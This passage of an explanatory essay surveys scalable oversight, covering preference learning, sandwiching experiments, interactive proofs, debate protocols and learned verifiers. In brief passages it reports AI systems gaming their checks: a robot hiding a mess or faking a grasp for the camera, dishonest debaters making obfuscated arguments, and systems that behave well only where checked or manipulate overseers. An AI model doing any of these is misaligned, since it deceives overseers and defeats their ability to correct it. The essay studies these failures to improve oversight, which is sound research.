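# Can a weaker overseer specify tasks it cannot perform?

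## Doing, specifying, checking and recognising are different abilities

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that it may do better than its supervisors. Training and using a model both require a person or program to tell good results from bad ones. During training, developers adjust the model according to some signal of success, such as a test result or a person's preference between two answers. Users later have to decide whether to accept what the model produces. The more capable the system is, the less likely it is that the person or program judging its results could have produced the good ones unaided.

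Checking delegated work is already difficult in software development. Many programmers now hand whole tasks to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code with little supervision. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), users verify the agents' output through tedious manual work, and unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of a program) may suit neither the task nor the user's expertise.

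An obvious remedy is to write down the requirements beforehand and accept only results that meet them. This works only if a person who cannot do a task can still state what counts as doing it. That is clearly possible sometimes, since a hospital can commission a lift without knowing how to build one, but it is hard to say when.

### Oversight as a problem of cost and of ability

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) first used the term for a situation in which a designer knows the correct objective, or at least has some way to evaluate it, but lacks the resources to evaluate it often. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot would maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training has to rely on quicker signals, such as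 whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot can score well on that signal by hiding the mess under a rug.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) anticipated domains too complex for people to evaluate directly, and proposed that AI assistants help with the evaluation. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) later defined the problem mainly in terms of ability, as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

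The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties, checks that are expensive and checks that are beyond the overseer's ability, and they call for different treatment. An overseer can still run an expensive check on a small sample and use the answers to calibrate cheaper checks. When the check is beyond the overseer's ability, more money may not help. In a talk on oversight methods, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) gave the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not understand the science cannot give the feedback needed to improve the report.

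### The four abilities and the basic terms

The overseer is the person or model that sets a task and decides whether to accept the result. It need not be human; *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) refers to a "human (or otherwise weak) evaluator". Four abilities affect how well an overseer does this. Execution is producing a result that does the task. Specification is stating, before seeing the result, what it must satisfy to count as doing the task. Checking is comparing the result with that statement. A verifier is the procedure that accepts or rejects the result, and a program, a person or a model can carry it out. Recognition is judging a result good or bad on seeing it, without a written statement to compare it with. An agent's generation-verification gap is the difference between how well it checks results and how well it produces them.

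Specifications vary widely in precision. Mathematicians can formalise an informal statement, which means translating it into a language whose proofs a program can check. One such language is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. For an essay or a piece of medical advice, the specification may be a rubric, a list of written criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to score the result. Some results also need a certificate, which is extra material that makes them easy to check. For example, a proof is a certificate that a theorem is true.

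A Sudoku puzzle shows how a specification and its verifier can go wrong separately. Every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. A checking program that tests the rows and columns but skips the boxes will accept some grids that break the rules, so it is not sound. A sound verifier never accepts a result that violates the specification, or does so only with a small stated probability. If a bug instead makes the program reject every grid with a 5 in the top left corner, it will reject correct solutions, so it is not complete. A complete verifier accepts every result that meets the specification, given a suitable certificate where one is necessary.

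Finally, suppose the program works perfectly, but the person who wrote the rules left out the one about boxes. The verifier is sound and complete with respect to those rules, but the grids it accepts may still be useless to anyone who wanted a Sudoku solution. The specification lacks faithfulness, because it does not express what its author meant. Further work on the verifier will not expose this mistake, since the verifier compares results with the specification, not with what the author intended.

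### Four cases in which the abilities come apart

A beginner who could never solve a hard Sudoku can state its rules in a sentence. The beginner can also check a finished grid in a few minutes, by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are unchanged. Complexity theorists study a general version of this situation under the name NP. But the beginner can't recognise a correct grid at a glance, because it looks much like the same grid with two digits exchanged.

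Perfect play in chess also has a short specification: in every position, choose a move that preserves the best result one can force against any reply. But checking a move against this specification requires considering each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on to the end of the game. In a position with a forced mate in two moves, a patient amateur can do this on paper. In an ordinary middlegame, there are far too many continuations for any computer to search, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in general. Anybody who knows the rules can easily check a less ambitious specification, "win this game". Even strong players of such games can fail to recognise a good move. Leike and colleagues cite Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go. They say that no human would have recommended the move and that it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

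*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that relied much more on recognition. The researchers wanted Hopper, a one-legged robot in a physics simulator, to do backflips. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. A programmer normally writes the reward function, the formula that calculates the reward from the behaviour, but the researchers learned it from human judgments instead.

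The robot began by moving at random. The software selected pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person marked which clip was better, or marked the two as equal or impossible to compare. A neural network then fitted an estimate of the reward to these judgments, on the assumption that

P(person prefers A to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

where R(A) is the total reward that the network predicts over clip A. Equal totals give each clip an even chance. If the total for A exceeds the total for B by 1, the person should prefer A about 73% of the time. The robot trained on this estimate while fresh comparisons kept correcting it, and the software favoured pairs on which several versions of the reward network disagreed. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, Hopper could flip, land upright and repeat the movement.

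People could recognise a backflip, but the goal could also be specified, at least roughly, and demonstrated. Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear how to write a suitable reward by hand, yet OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), includes a handwritten one. OpenAI staff spent two hours on a formula that multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows mainly with height. A robot learned to flip from this formula, though much less elegantly than from human feedback. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) later described an agent that learned the backflip from one video demonstration together with human ratings. The judges in the original experiment were also well informed, since the researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that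 comparing clips was faster than writing a formula and captured a quality that the formula missed.

That advantage may grow as the goal becomes harder to write down. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), 300 human queries were enough to train Hopper to do two backflips in a single jump. A reward for this has to count rotations, so it must depend on the robot's past movement as well as its present state. An agent whose learned reward ignored past movement failed. But a judge who relies on appearances can be deceived by them. OpenAI reports that a robot being trained to grasp objects placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers had to add thick white lines to help the evaluators judge depth.

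Conversely, people can perform a task without being able to explain how they do it. Knowledge that people use but cannot put into words is called tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, the philosopher Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He could ride a bicycle without being able to say how he kept his balance, and he observed that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how it works and still keep cycling.

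The cyclist can easily specify the result, which is to cover a hundred metres without putting a foot down, but cannot state the method. Leike and colleagues likewise distinguish learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. An overseer who cannot describe the method is therefore no worse off than many skilled performers. A more serious problem arises when the standard for the result is also tacit. Leike and colleagues expect this to be common, since users often have only an implicit understanding of their objective. The inelegant backflip is a small example, because the researchers could see what was wrong with it but their formula did not account for that flaw.

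The four cases combine the abilities differently:

| Task | Execute | Specify | Check against the specification | Recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku, for a beginner | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perfect play in chess, for anyone | No | Yes | No cheap method known | Not reliably |
| Simulated backflip, for the researchers | Not by direct demonstration | Roughly, after two hours' work | Yes, against the rough formula | Yes |
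| Riding a bicycle, for a cyclist | Yes | The result, but not the method | Yes | Yes |

### Weaker at what?

Whether an overseer is weaker than the system it oversees depends on the ability in question. A Sudoku beginner who solves puzzles poorly can still check a finished one well. Circumstances alone, such as a time limit, can also make a competent judge weak. A reader who cannot answer questions about a long story after five minutes may answer them well after thirty.

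An overseer's inability to perform a task also leaves open who should set the standard for it. Aristotle discussed a similar problem in *Politics* (book III, chapter 11), where he asked whether ordinary citizens should elect magistrates and hold them to account. He considered the objection that only someone who could heal the sick can judge whether a physician has healed them, and that the same holds in every profession. Part of his answer was that many people together may judge as well as the experts or better. He also counted intelligent people who have studied medicine, as well as those who practise it, as competent judges of it. He argued that in some arts the maker is neither the only judge nor the best one. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

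The argument about users is most convincing when it concerns purpose. The householder knows who will live in the house and what they need from it, and skill in building does not supply that knowledge. The argument is less convincing for qualities the user cannot see. A householder may discover that the foundations are bad only when the walls crack, and a patient who feels better may not be cured. Aristotle's judges also assess a finished product, whereas a specification has to exist before the product does. Someone overseeing a capable AI system will often know what the result is for, as the householder does, but may be unable to tell whether it is sound, like the patient. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) draws a similar distinction for software projects: even if an AI agent foresees the effects of a choice more accurately than the engineers do, the right to make that choice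 stays with the project's owners, who answer for its costs and risks.

### Sandwiching, and the part it leaves out

Experiments on weaker overseers need someone who can judge the result, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the oversight worked. The standard solution is sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues took from a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical participants but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts or anything they have written, and stop when they believe they have succeeded. The experts assess the outcome only after this, and the experimenters can then revise the oversight method and try again. In Cotra's illustration, people who have no clinical training and may not consult a clinician or the medical literature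 try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice.

Bowman and colleagues ran a reduced version of the design. Participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests in school, university and professional subjects. The other used questions from the QuALITY dataset about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. People who worked with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. The samples were small, with 100 questions and four participants per task. The researchers had excluded a fifth participant from each group who did too well without help to count as a non-expert (84% against 57% for the others on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on the stories).

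Each question in this experiment had one correct option, so the participants did not have to specify what would count as a good answer. The result is evidence that people can get better answers from an unreliable but knowledgeable system once somebody else has set the standard. The experiment did not test whether they could have set it themselves, and Michael has proposed a variant, "specification sandwiching", to study that question. A person begins with naive preferences, and an AI system helps them work out what they want and how to state it. The process succeeds if the person afterwards regards the new specification as better. Michael distinguishes a specification gap, between what people want and what they say, from an idealisation gap, between what they think they want and what they would want on reflection. A specification that faithfully states what a person thinks they want closes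 only the first gap, because the person may be mistaken about what they want. Michael conceded that an AI system might manipulate a person into approving the revision, and he presented the proposal as an open research problem, without experimental results.

Whether a weaker overseer can specify a task it cannot perform depends on four questions. Can the overseer write the specification, or does it only have a sense of what looks right? Does the specification faithfully capture what the overseer wants? Can anyone check results against it with the resources the overseer has? And does it still separate good results from bad ones under optimisation pressure, when a system searches hard for results that score well on it or is trained to produce them?

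Christiano and colleagues ran into the problem of optimisation pressure with the video game Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The learned reward captured only part of the aim. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the same rally repeated endlessly. The researchers generated the comparisons for these tests from the game's true score, so human error does not explain the failure. The comparisons covered only play from an agent that had barely begun to learn.

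## What complexity theory guarantees a weak verifier

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input. Some of its theorems show that a verifier with few resources can check the work of a solver with far more, even when the solver is trying to deceive it. These theorems are the strongest guarantees a weak overseer can have, but they hold only under exact conditions.

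### Short certificates

Theorists call a procedure efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input, such as the square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient procedure can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an efficient procedure can check.

The standard example of an NP question is satisfiability. Given a list of conditions on variables that are each true or false, does some assignment meet them all? A small instance has three variables and five conditions:

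- x or y or z
- not x, or not y, or z
- not x, or y, or not z
- x, or not y, or not z
- not x, or not y, or not z

Setting x to true and y and z to false satisfies all five conditions. The truth of x satisfies the first and fourth, the falsity of y satisfies the second and fifth, and the falsity of z satisfies the third. This assignment is the certificate, and checking it means looking at each condition once. Someone without it could try all eight assignments. With 100 variables, the certificate has only 100 entries, but there are about 10^30 assignments, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Practical solvers are much faster on many large instances. No known method is fast on every instance, and most theorists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

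Membership in NP guarantees a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". If a formula with 100 variables has no satisfying assignment, there is no known general way to prove this with a short certificate.

Claims about strategy are harder still. "White has a winning strategy" means that White has a first move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a second move, and so on, until White wins within some limit on the length of the game. Logicians write such claims as quantified formulas. A very small one is "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true", which is true because y can always be the opposite of x. A prover can certify it in two lines by listing the right y for each x. In a formula with 50 such pairs, each choice of y can depend on everything that came before it, so the full list can run to 2^50 lines, about a quadrillion, even though the formula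 itself fits on a page.

Questions of this kind belong to PSPACE, the class of questions that a procedure can answer using memory limited to a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and theorists believe it is much larger.

### Checking by asking questions

An interactive proof replaces the fixed certificate with a conversation between a prover with unlimited computing power and an efficient verifier who may toss coins. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover may convince the verifier of a false claim with probability above 1/3. Repeating the conversation and taking the majority verdict makes both kinds of error arbitrarily rare.

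Lecture notes from Georgetown University explain why conversation and randomness both seem necessary. If the verifier tossed no coins, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole exchange beforehand, which would be an ordinary NP certificate. If the verifier tossed coins but asked no questions, it could verify only the problems in a class called MA, which many theorists believe is no larger than NP.

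The basic tool is the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier confirm the sum of a polynomial over exponentially many inputs without adding them up. One use is to count the assignments that satisfy a formula. Take the two conditions "x or y" and "not y, or z". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The first condition becomes x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails, and the second becomes 1 − y + yz. Their product,

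g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz),

equals 1 exactly when both conditions hold, so the sum of g over the eight assignments is the number of solutions. The true number is 4.

The two parties work modulo 13, keeping only remainders after division by 13. There are only eight possible assignments, so no two possible counts have the same remainder. In the first round, the prover leaves x free, sums g over all assignments to y and z, and sends the resulting polynomial in x. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then draws a random number from 0 to 12 and substitutes it for x. The polynomial's value at that number becomes the total the prover must justify in the second round, which leaves y free. The third round does the same for z. Finally, the verifier computes g once, at the three random numbers, and compares the result with the final total.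 In the runs below, the verifier draws 3, 5 and 7.

| Step | Honest prover, claiming 4 | Cheating prover, claiming 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial in x | 2x + 1, with values 1 and 3, total 4 | x + 2, with values 2 and 3, total 5 |
| Its value at x = 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Polynomial in y | 2y² − 7y + 6, with values 6 and 1, total 7 | 5y² + 4y + 11, with values 11 and 7, total 5 |
| Its value at y = 5 | 8 | 0 |
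| Polynomial in z | 4z + 2, with values 2 and 6, total 8 | 1 − 2z, with values 1 and 12, total 0 |
| Its value at z = 7 | 4 | 0 |
| The verifier's own g(3, 5, 7) | 4, so accept | 4, so reject |

The cheating prover passes every check until the last. To support the false total, it has to send a false polynomial in the first round, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at most at d points. The polynomials x + 2 and 2x + 1 agree only at x = 1. If the verifier had drawn 1, the prover could have continued honestly and escaped detection. Any other draw leaves it with another false total to defend. The false polynomial in y matches the true one only at 2 and 3, and the false polynomial in z matches at one point.

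Adding these chances over the rounds shows that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most m·d/|F|, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest degree of any variable and |F| is the number of values the arithmetic uses. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give a full proof. In this example the bound is 3 × 2/13, or 46%, which is a poor guarantee. Replacing 13 with a 128-bit prime lowers the bound to below one in 10^37.

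For 100 variables, the verifier reads 100 short polynomials and evaluates g once. The same protocol can show that a formula has no solutions by confirming a count of zero. Adi Shamir built on it to prove that IP = PSPACE, meaning that interactive proofs can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. An efficient verifier could therefore check a claim that White can force a win within a set number of moves, though no short certificate for such a claim is known.

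The prover in these protocols may have to do an astronomical amount of work. An overseer using a real machine needs a protocol in which proving a result takes little more work than computing it. *Delegating Computation* (2008), by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, provides one for a client who can write a program but lacks the computing power to run it. The client expresses the program as a circuit, a network of simple operations arranged in layers. The prover claims an output, and a run of sum-check reduces this claim to one about the values one layer closer to the input. The process repeats until the remaining claim is only about the input, which the client can check directly.

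According to MIT, the prover's time is polynomial in the size of the circuit, while the verifier's time grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, and only slightly with the total number of operations. For a trillion operations arranged in a thousand layers, verifying takes much less time than running the computation. If each operation has to wait for the one before, there are about as many layers as operations, and verifying is no longer faster. The circuit's wiring must also be regular enough for a short program to describe it.

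These protocols assume exact numbers, but neural networks usually run on floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, adapts the method so that the verifier tolerates small discrepancies. The larger the prover's initial error is relative to that tolerance, the less likely the prover is to pass.

### Debate and the human oracle

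In the last step of the example, the verifier evaluated a logical formula at x = 3, y = 5 and z = 7, which are not truth values. Evaluating at such points helps the verifier catch lies, because a lie about a single assignment changes the polynomial almost everywhere. But this works only if someone can turn the specification into a polynomial. A person who commissions a legal contract has no such formula. They have people who can judge whether a clause is acceptable, but who cannot evaluate the contract with a clause set to a number like 7.

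Theorists model a judge of this kind as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reaches them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE no longer holds when computations can consult an oracle. Debate can make up for this loss by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, who rules only on the narrow point where they finally disagree. Earlier theoretical work had shown that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE even with an oracle, but the honest side might have needed exponential time to win.

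Doubly-efficient debate removes that requirement for a narrower set of tasks. The specification is a procedure of T steps, possibly written in ordinary language, some of which require human judgement. Debater A carries out the procedure and writes down every step. Debater B names one step as wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. B can find any mistake by redoing the work, and if there is none, whichever step B names will pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater needs time of order T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed as T grows.

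People don't always judge the same question the same way, so a second theorem allows for chance in their judgments. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Debater A excludes a study and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would see the flaw. If debater B objects, raters examine that study, and A wins if the proportion who see the flaw is close enough to A's estimate.

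The number of human judgements does not depend on T, but it now grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final verdict is to the individual judgements. If every judgement's probability shifts by up to one percentage point, the verdict's probability may shift by up to K points. For K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The constants were chosen for the proof, and a version that the researchers checked in Lean uses different ones, but the theorem alone does not describe a practical procedure.

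The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that a person with enough time could have checked the entire transcript. It doesn't cover a system that reaches correct answers by methods nobody can write out in checkable steps.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Long transcripts take a lot of work to judge, so many debate designs let the debaters split a claim into smaller claims and argue about only one of them. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions under such rules. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

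Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to be composite but that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, then picks some number X and offers two supporting claims, that there is no factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater can run a fast test that proves factors exist, so it can say that there is a mistake somewhere. To say which supporting claim is false, it would have to learn something about where the factors are, and if the claims were split further, it would have to find them.

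An honest debater with a long, correct argument can be in a similar position. Its opponent says that some step must be wrong without saying which, and every step the judge checks is sound. In the dishonest case, almost every step checked is sound too. If one step in a thousand is false, checking ten at random finds it 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano did not expect the factoring example to fool anyone, because it does not look like an honest argument. They worried more about the physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. They repeatedly chose a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. Eventually the debater had either a true claim to defend or enough false premises to support the false answer.

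They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it invalid. Experts often have good reasons for a belief that meet neither condition, because those reasons rely on concepts and experience that a layperson cannot check step by step.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement decides the outcome.

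Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, nine of them true, and neither side knows which one is false. Under the older rules, an opponent who guesses attacks the false one a tenth of the time. Under the newer rules, the estimator can say that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false, so the main claim fails. The prover earns a reward only by showing where these numbers are wrong, and it knows no more than the estimator.

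An honest prover is guaranteed to win on average if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, whatever the estimator does. For any dishonest prover, there is also guaranteed to be an estimator with somewhat more computing power that keeps the prover's average reward low, whether or not the argument is stable. The extra computing power needed grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim per split, so the prover has to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

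An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and the claim is that most do. Reversing a quarter of the favourable studies would produce a tie, so in the worst case an error of 1/4 in each favourable study is enough to overturn the claim, and ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that are all essential, ρ is 10. Mathematical proofs also depend on every step, which makes them bad candidates for debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean instead.

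Stability also affects how difficult training is. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the reward is 1/256, which is a weak training signal. If the prover can find only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects that argument even when the claim is true.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructing it requires the correct answers, so the proof does not show that training would find it. The result is also recent, and a July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

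### A single prover, and a person who makes mistakes

Debate needs two systems of comparable ability, one of which must have a reason to be truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic and ask what a single prover can achieve when the task depends on human judgements. For tasks in general, a single prover can achieve little, because if the outcome depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

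Protocols exist for two special cases. In the first, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier needs to query it only once. A database can be extended into such a polynomial, but there is no particular reason to think that human judgement can. In the second, the task is robust, meaning that its outcome stays the same even if a fraction ε of the judgements change. The verifier can then make spot checks, and the protocol that needs the fewest uses on the order of 1/ε, or about a hundred when ε is 1%. Because that protocol relies on cryptography, it is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time.

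Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a verdict that depends on a few of their answers means little. They add that redundancy can make many tasks robust, for instance by taking the majority view of several people. This works less well for their own example, a legal contract. Suppose a contract has T clauses and one bad clause ruins it. (The paper on doubly-efficient debate mentions companies and governments that lost millions to a misplaced comma.) If five people judge each clause, changing three of the 5T answers can still reverse the verdict. The task is therefore robust only for ε below 3/(5T), and the verifier needs more than 1.6 judgements per clause, which is no less work than having one person read the whole contract.

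In all these protocols, the verifier carries out its own steps perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a human verifier who converses with a language model and sometimes makes mistakes. In its running example, the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser reviews it. The organiser lists the J requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and checks one at random in each round. If the schedule contains a conflict, a correct check finds it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says. Each passed check adds a calculated amount of evidence, which is smaller if the organiser is error-prone. The organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out. The probability of ever accepting a false claim then stays below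 a level chosen beforehand.

Suppose there are 20 requirements, the limit on false acceptance is 5%, and the organiser carries out 99.9% of checks correctly. By the formulas, a schedule must then pass 59 checks to be accepted. If the model always answers adequately, the theorem guarantees that a sound schedule passes about 94% of the time. If the organiser is right only 90% of the time, the schedule must pass 66 checks, and the guarantee falls to about 0.1%, because a single slip can cause a sound schedule to be rejected. In either case, it would be quicker to read through all 20 requirements in order.

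Random checks are more valuable when a single mistake affects many of them, as in sum-check. The paper gives another example, a test of whether C is the product of two large matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes much less work than multiplying the matrices, and it exposes a wrong product at least half the time, wherever the mistake is. Five such tests, carried out correctly, miss a wrong product at most once in 32 times.

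In Zhang and colleagues' theory, how often a check catches a false claim and how reliably people perform it must be established for each application. Their simulations used a second language model in place of the person, so the human side of the theory remains untested. Answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models, but not for others.

### Checking what a machine has learned

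A specification can also be statistical. A bank might want a rule for spotting fraudulent payments whose error rate is close to that of the best rule in some large family. The bank needs only 10,000 labelled payments to measure one rule's error rate to within about one percentage point. Showing that no other rule in the family does much better is harder, and ordinarily takes as much data as learning the rule itself.

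In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff asked whether help from an untrusted prover could make checking a learned rule easier than learning one. They call the problem PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", the standard theory of learning from examples. For some families of rules, the verifier needs far fewer labelled examples than a learner would. For others, it can use randomly drawn examples, which are easier to get, while the prover has to choose particular cases and have them labelled. They also describe a family for which verification takes as many examples as learning.

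The verifier may itself have to be learned. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) considers a verifier that reads a step-by-step solution and reports the first faulty step. The learner chooses among candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, using solutions in which someone has marked the first error. The number of solutions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a million candidates, about 1,850 marked solutions are enough to be 99% sure of an error rate below 1%.

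That error rate applies only to solutions like those in the training data. A reasoning system that learns where its solution was rejected can change that step and try again until something passes. The solution that passes may still be wrong, because after many attempts it may look unlike anything the verifier was trained on. Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal, a verifier that accepts no faulty solution to most problems. If each problem has only a few approved solutions and the learner sees them all, the number of examples needed still grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers, which is about 14 for a million candidates. The number of examples can grow in proportion to the number of candidates itself if problems have many correct solutions, the learner sees only one of them at random, and the verifier must accept most of the others.

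### Where the specification comes from

All of these results assume that someone has already decided what counts as correct. That standard is a formula in satisfiability and sum-check, and a program in delegated computation. A client who delegates learns that the machine ran the program, but not whether the program computes the right thing. In PAC verification the standard is the labels and the measure of error, and in the work on learned verifiers it is someone's labelling of the faulty steps. The conference organiser relies on a list of requirements, which may be incomplete, as the Sudoku rules without the boxes were.

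Debate has the same problem, even though it consults people instead of a written formula. It still follows a written procedure, and Zhang and colleagues observe that in the debate and single-prover theorems, human judgements define what is correct. Under that definition, if every reader of a contract overlooks a clause that shifts all liability to the buyer, the clause is acceptable and the protocol has worked as intended.

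The theorems tolerate some imperfection in the judges. Doubly-efficient debate allows some randomness in their answers, and the single-prover protocols allow a small fraction of wrong answers. Neither allowance covers an error that most judges share, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic mistakes in human input as an open problem. None of the theorems establishes faithfulness, so an overseer who relies on them must establish it another way.

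## Is checking easier than doing? The argument and its premises

Most work that people delegate never takes the form of a formula, a program or a written procedure, so the theorems on interactive proofs and debate do not cover it. The case for overseeing it rests on a looser principle, that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI at the time, defended this principle in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the backflip experiment and the work on debate, holds a similar view. Both apply it to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The argument runs as follows:

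1. For most tasks worth delegating, checking a result is easier than producing it.
2. Research is such a task, and so is alignment research in particular.
3. Overseers can therefore direct systems that outperform them, by rewarding results that pass their checks and discarding results they cannot check.

Leike's goal was limited to building an automated researcher that would make faster progress on alignment than people can, while people concentrated on evaluating its work. He did not expect people to solve the whole alignment problem themselves.

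### The evidence from everyday delegation

Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never have played in. Shoppers compare smartphones they could not build, and firms assess employees in far less time than the employees spend working. Leike takes these cases as evidence that the principle holds well beyond mathematics. Christiano makes the same claim about research and development in almost every field, from theoretical computer science to chip design. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of Instagram. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for such a website, but checking that it works takes little time.

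In all these cases, either the judge can see the quality that matters or somebody else has already set the standard. The rules of football, for example, define what counts as a goal. A visitor to Instagram can see whether the photographs load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. Leike himself described a market, nutritional supplements, in which buyers cannot see what matters. Measuring a supplement's ingredients takes expensive laboratory equipment, and many supplements do not contain what their labels claim.

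He also listed exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is one's signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. When Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, repeated the point about signatures, an audience member replied that digital signatures work the other way round. Only the holder of a secret key can produce one, but anyone can verify it. Cryptographers designed them to be easy to check, so the difficulty of checking a task depends partly on the form of result the overseer asks for.

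Even where the principle holds, it means only that checking is easier than doing for the same agent. An expert might need 1,000 hours to write a program and 50 to review it, while a novice might be unable to review it in any amount of time. Leike claimed that people with AI assistance have an advantage over a "similarly smart" AI system, so the assistance has to make up any difference in ability between the people and the system.

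In his 2023 talk, Leike described how this might work in stages. People can reliably judge some tasks, such as whether a reported bug in a program is real, and can use those judgements to train an assistant that looks for bugs. With its help they can judge a whole code base, which they could not have done alone, and then train a more capable assistant on tasks of that kind. The process can continue, but each new assistant does work that people cannot judge directly. Leike saw two difficulties. Overseers need to know how many stages of help a task requires, and he did not know how they would find out. A system that understood how much help a task requires better than its overseers did might also behave well only on the tasks they could check.

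### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued against the general principle that checking is easier than doing in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops, such as a program that only prints a word. But no general method can determine whether any given program halts, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

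To prove this, suppose a program H could take any program as input and correctly output "halts" or "runs forever". One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so no such H exists.

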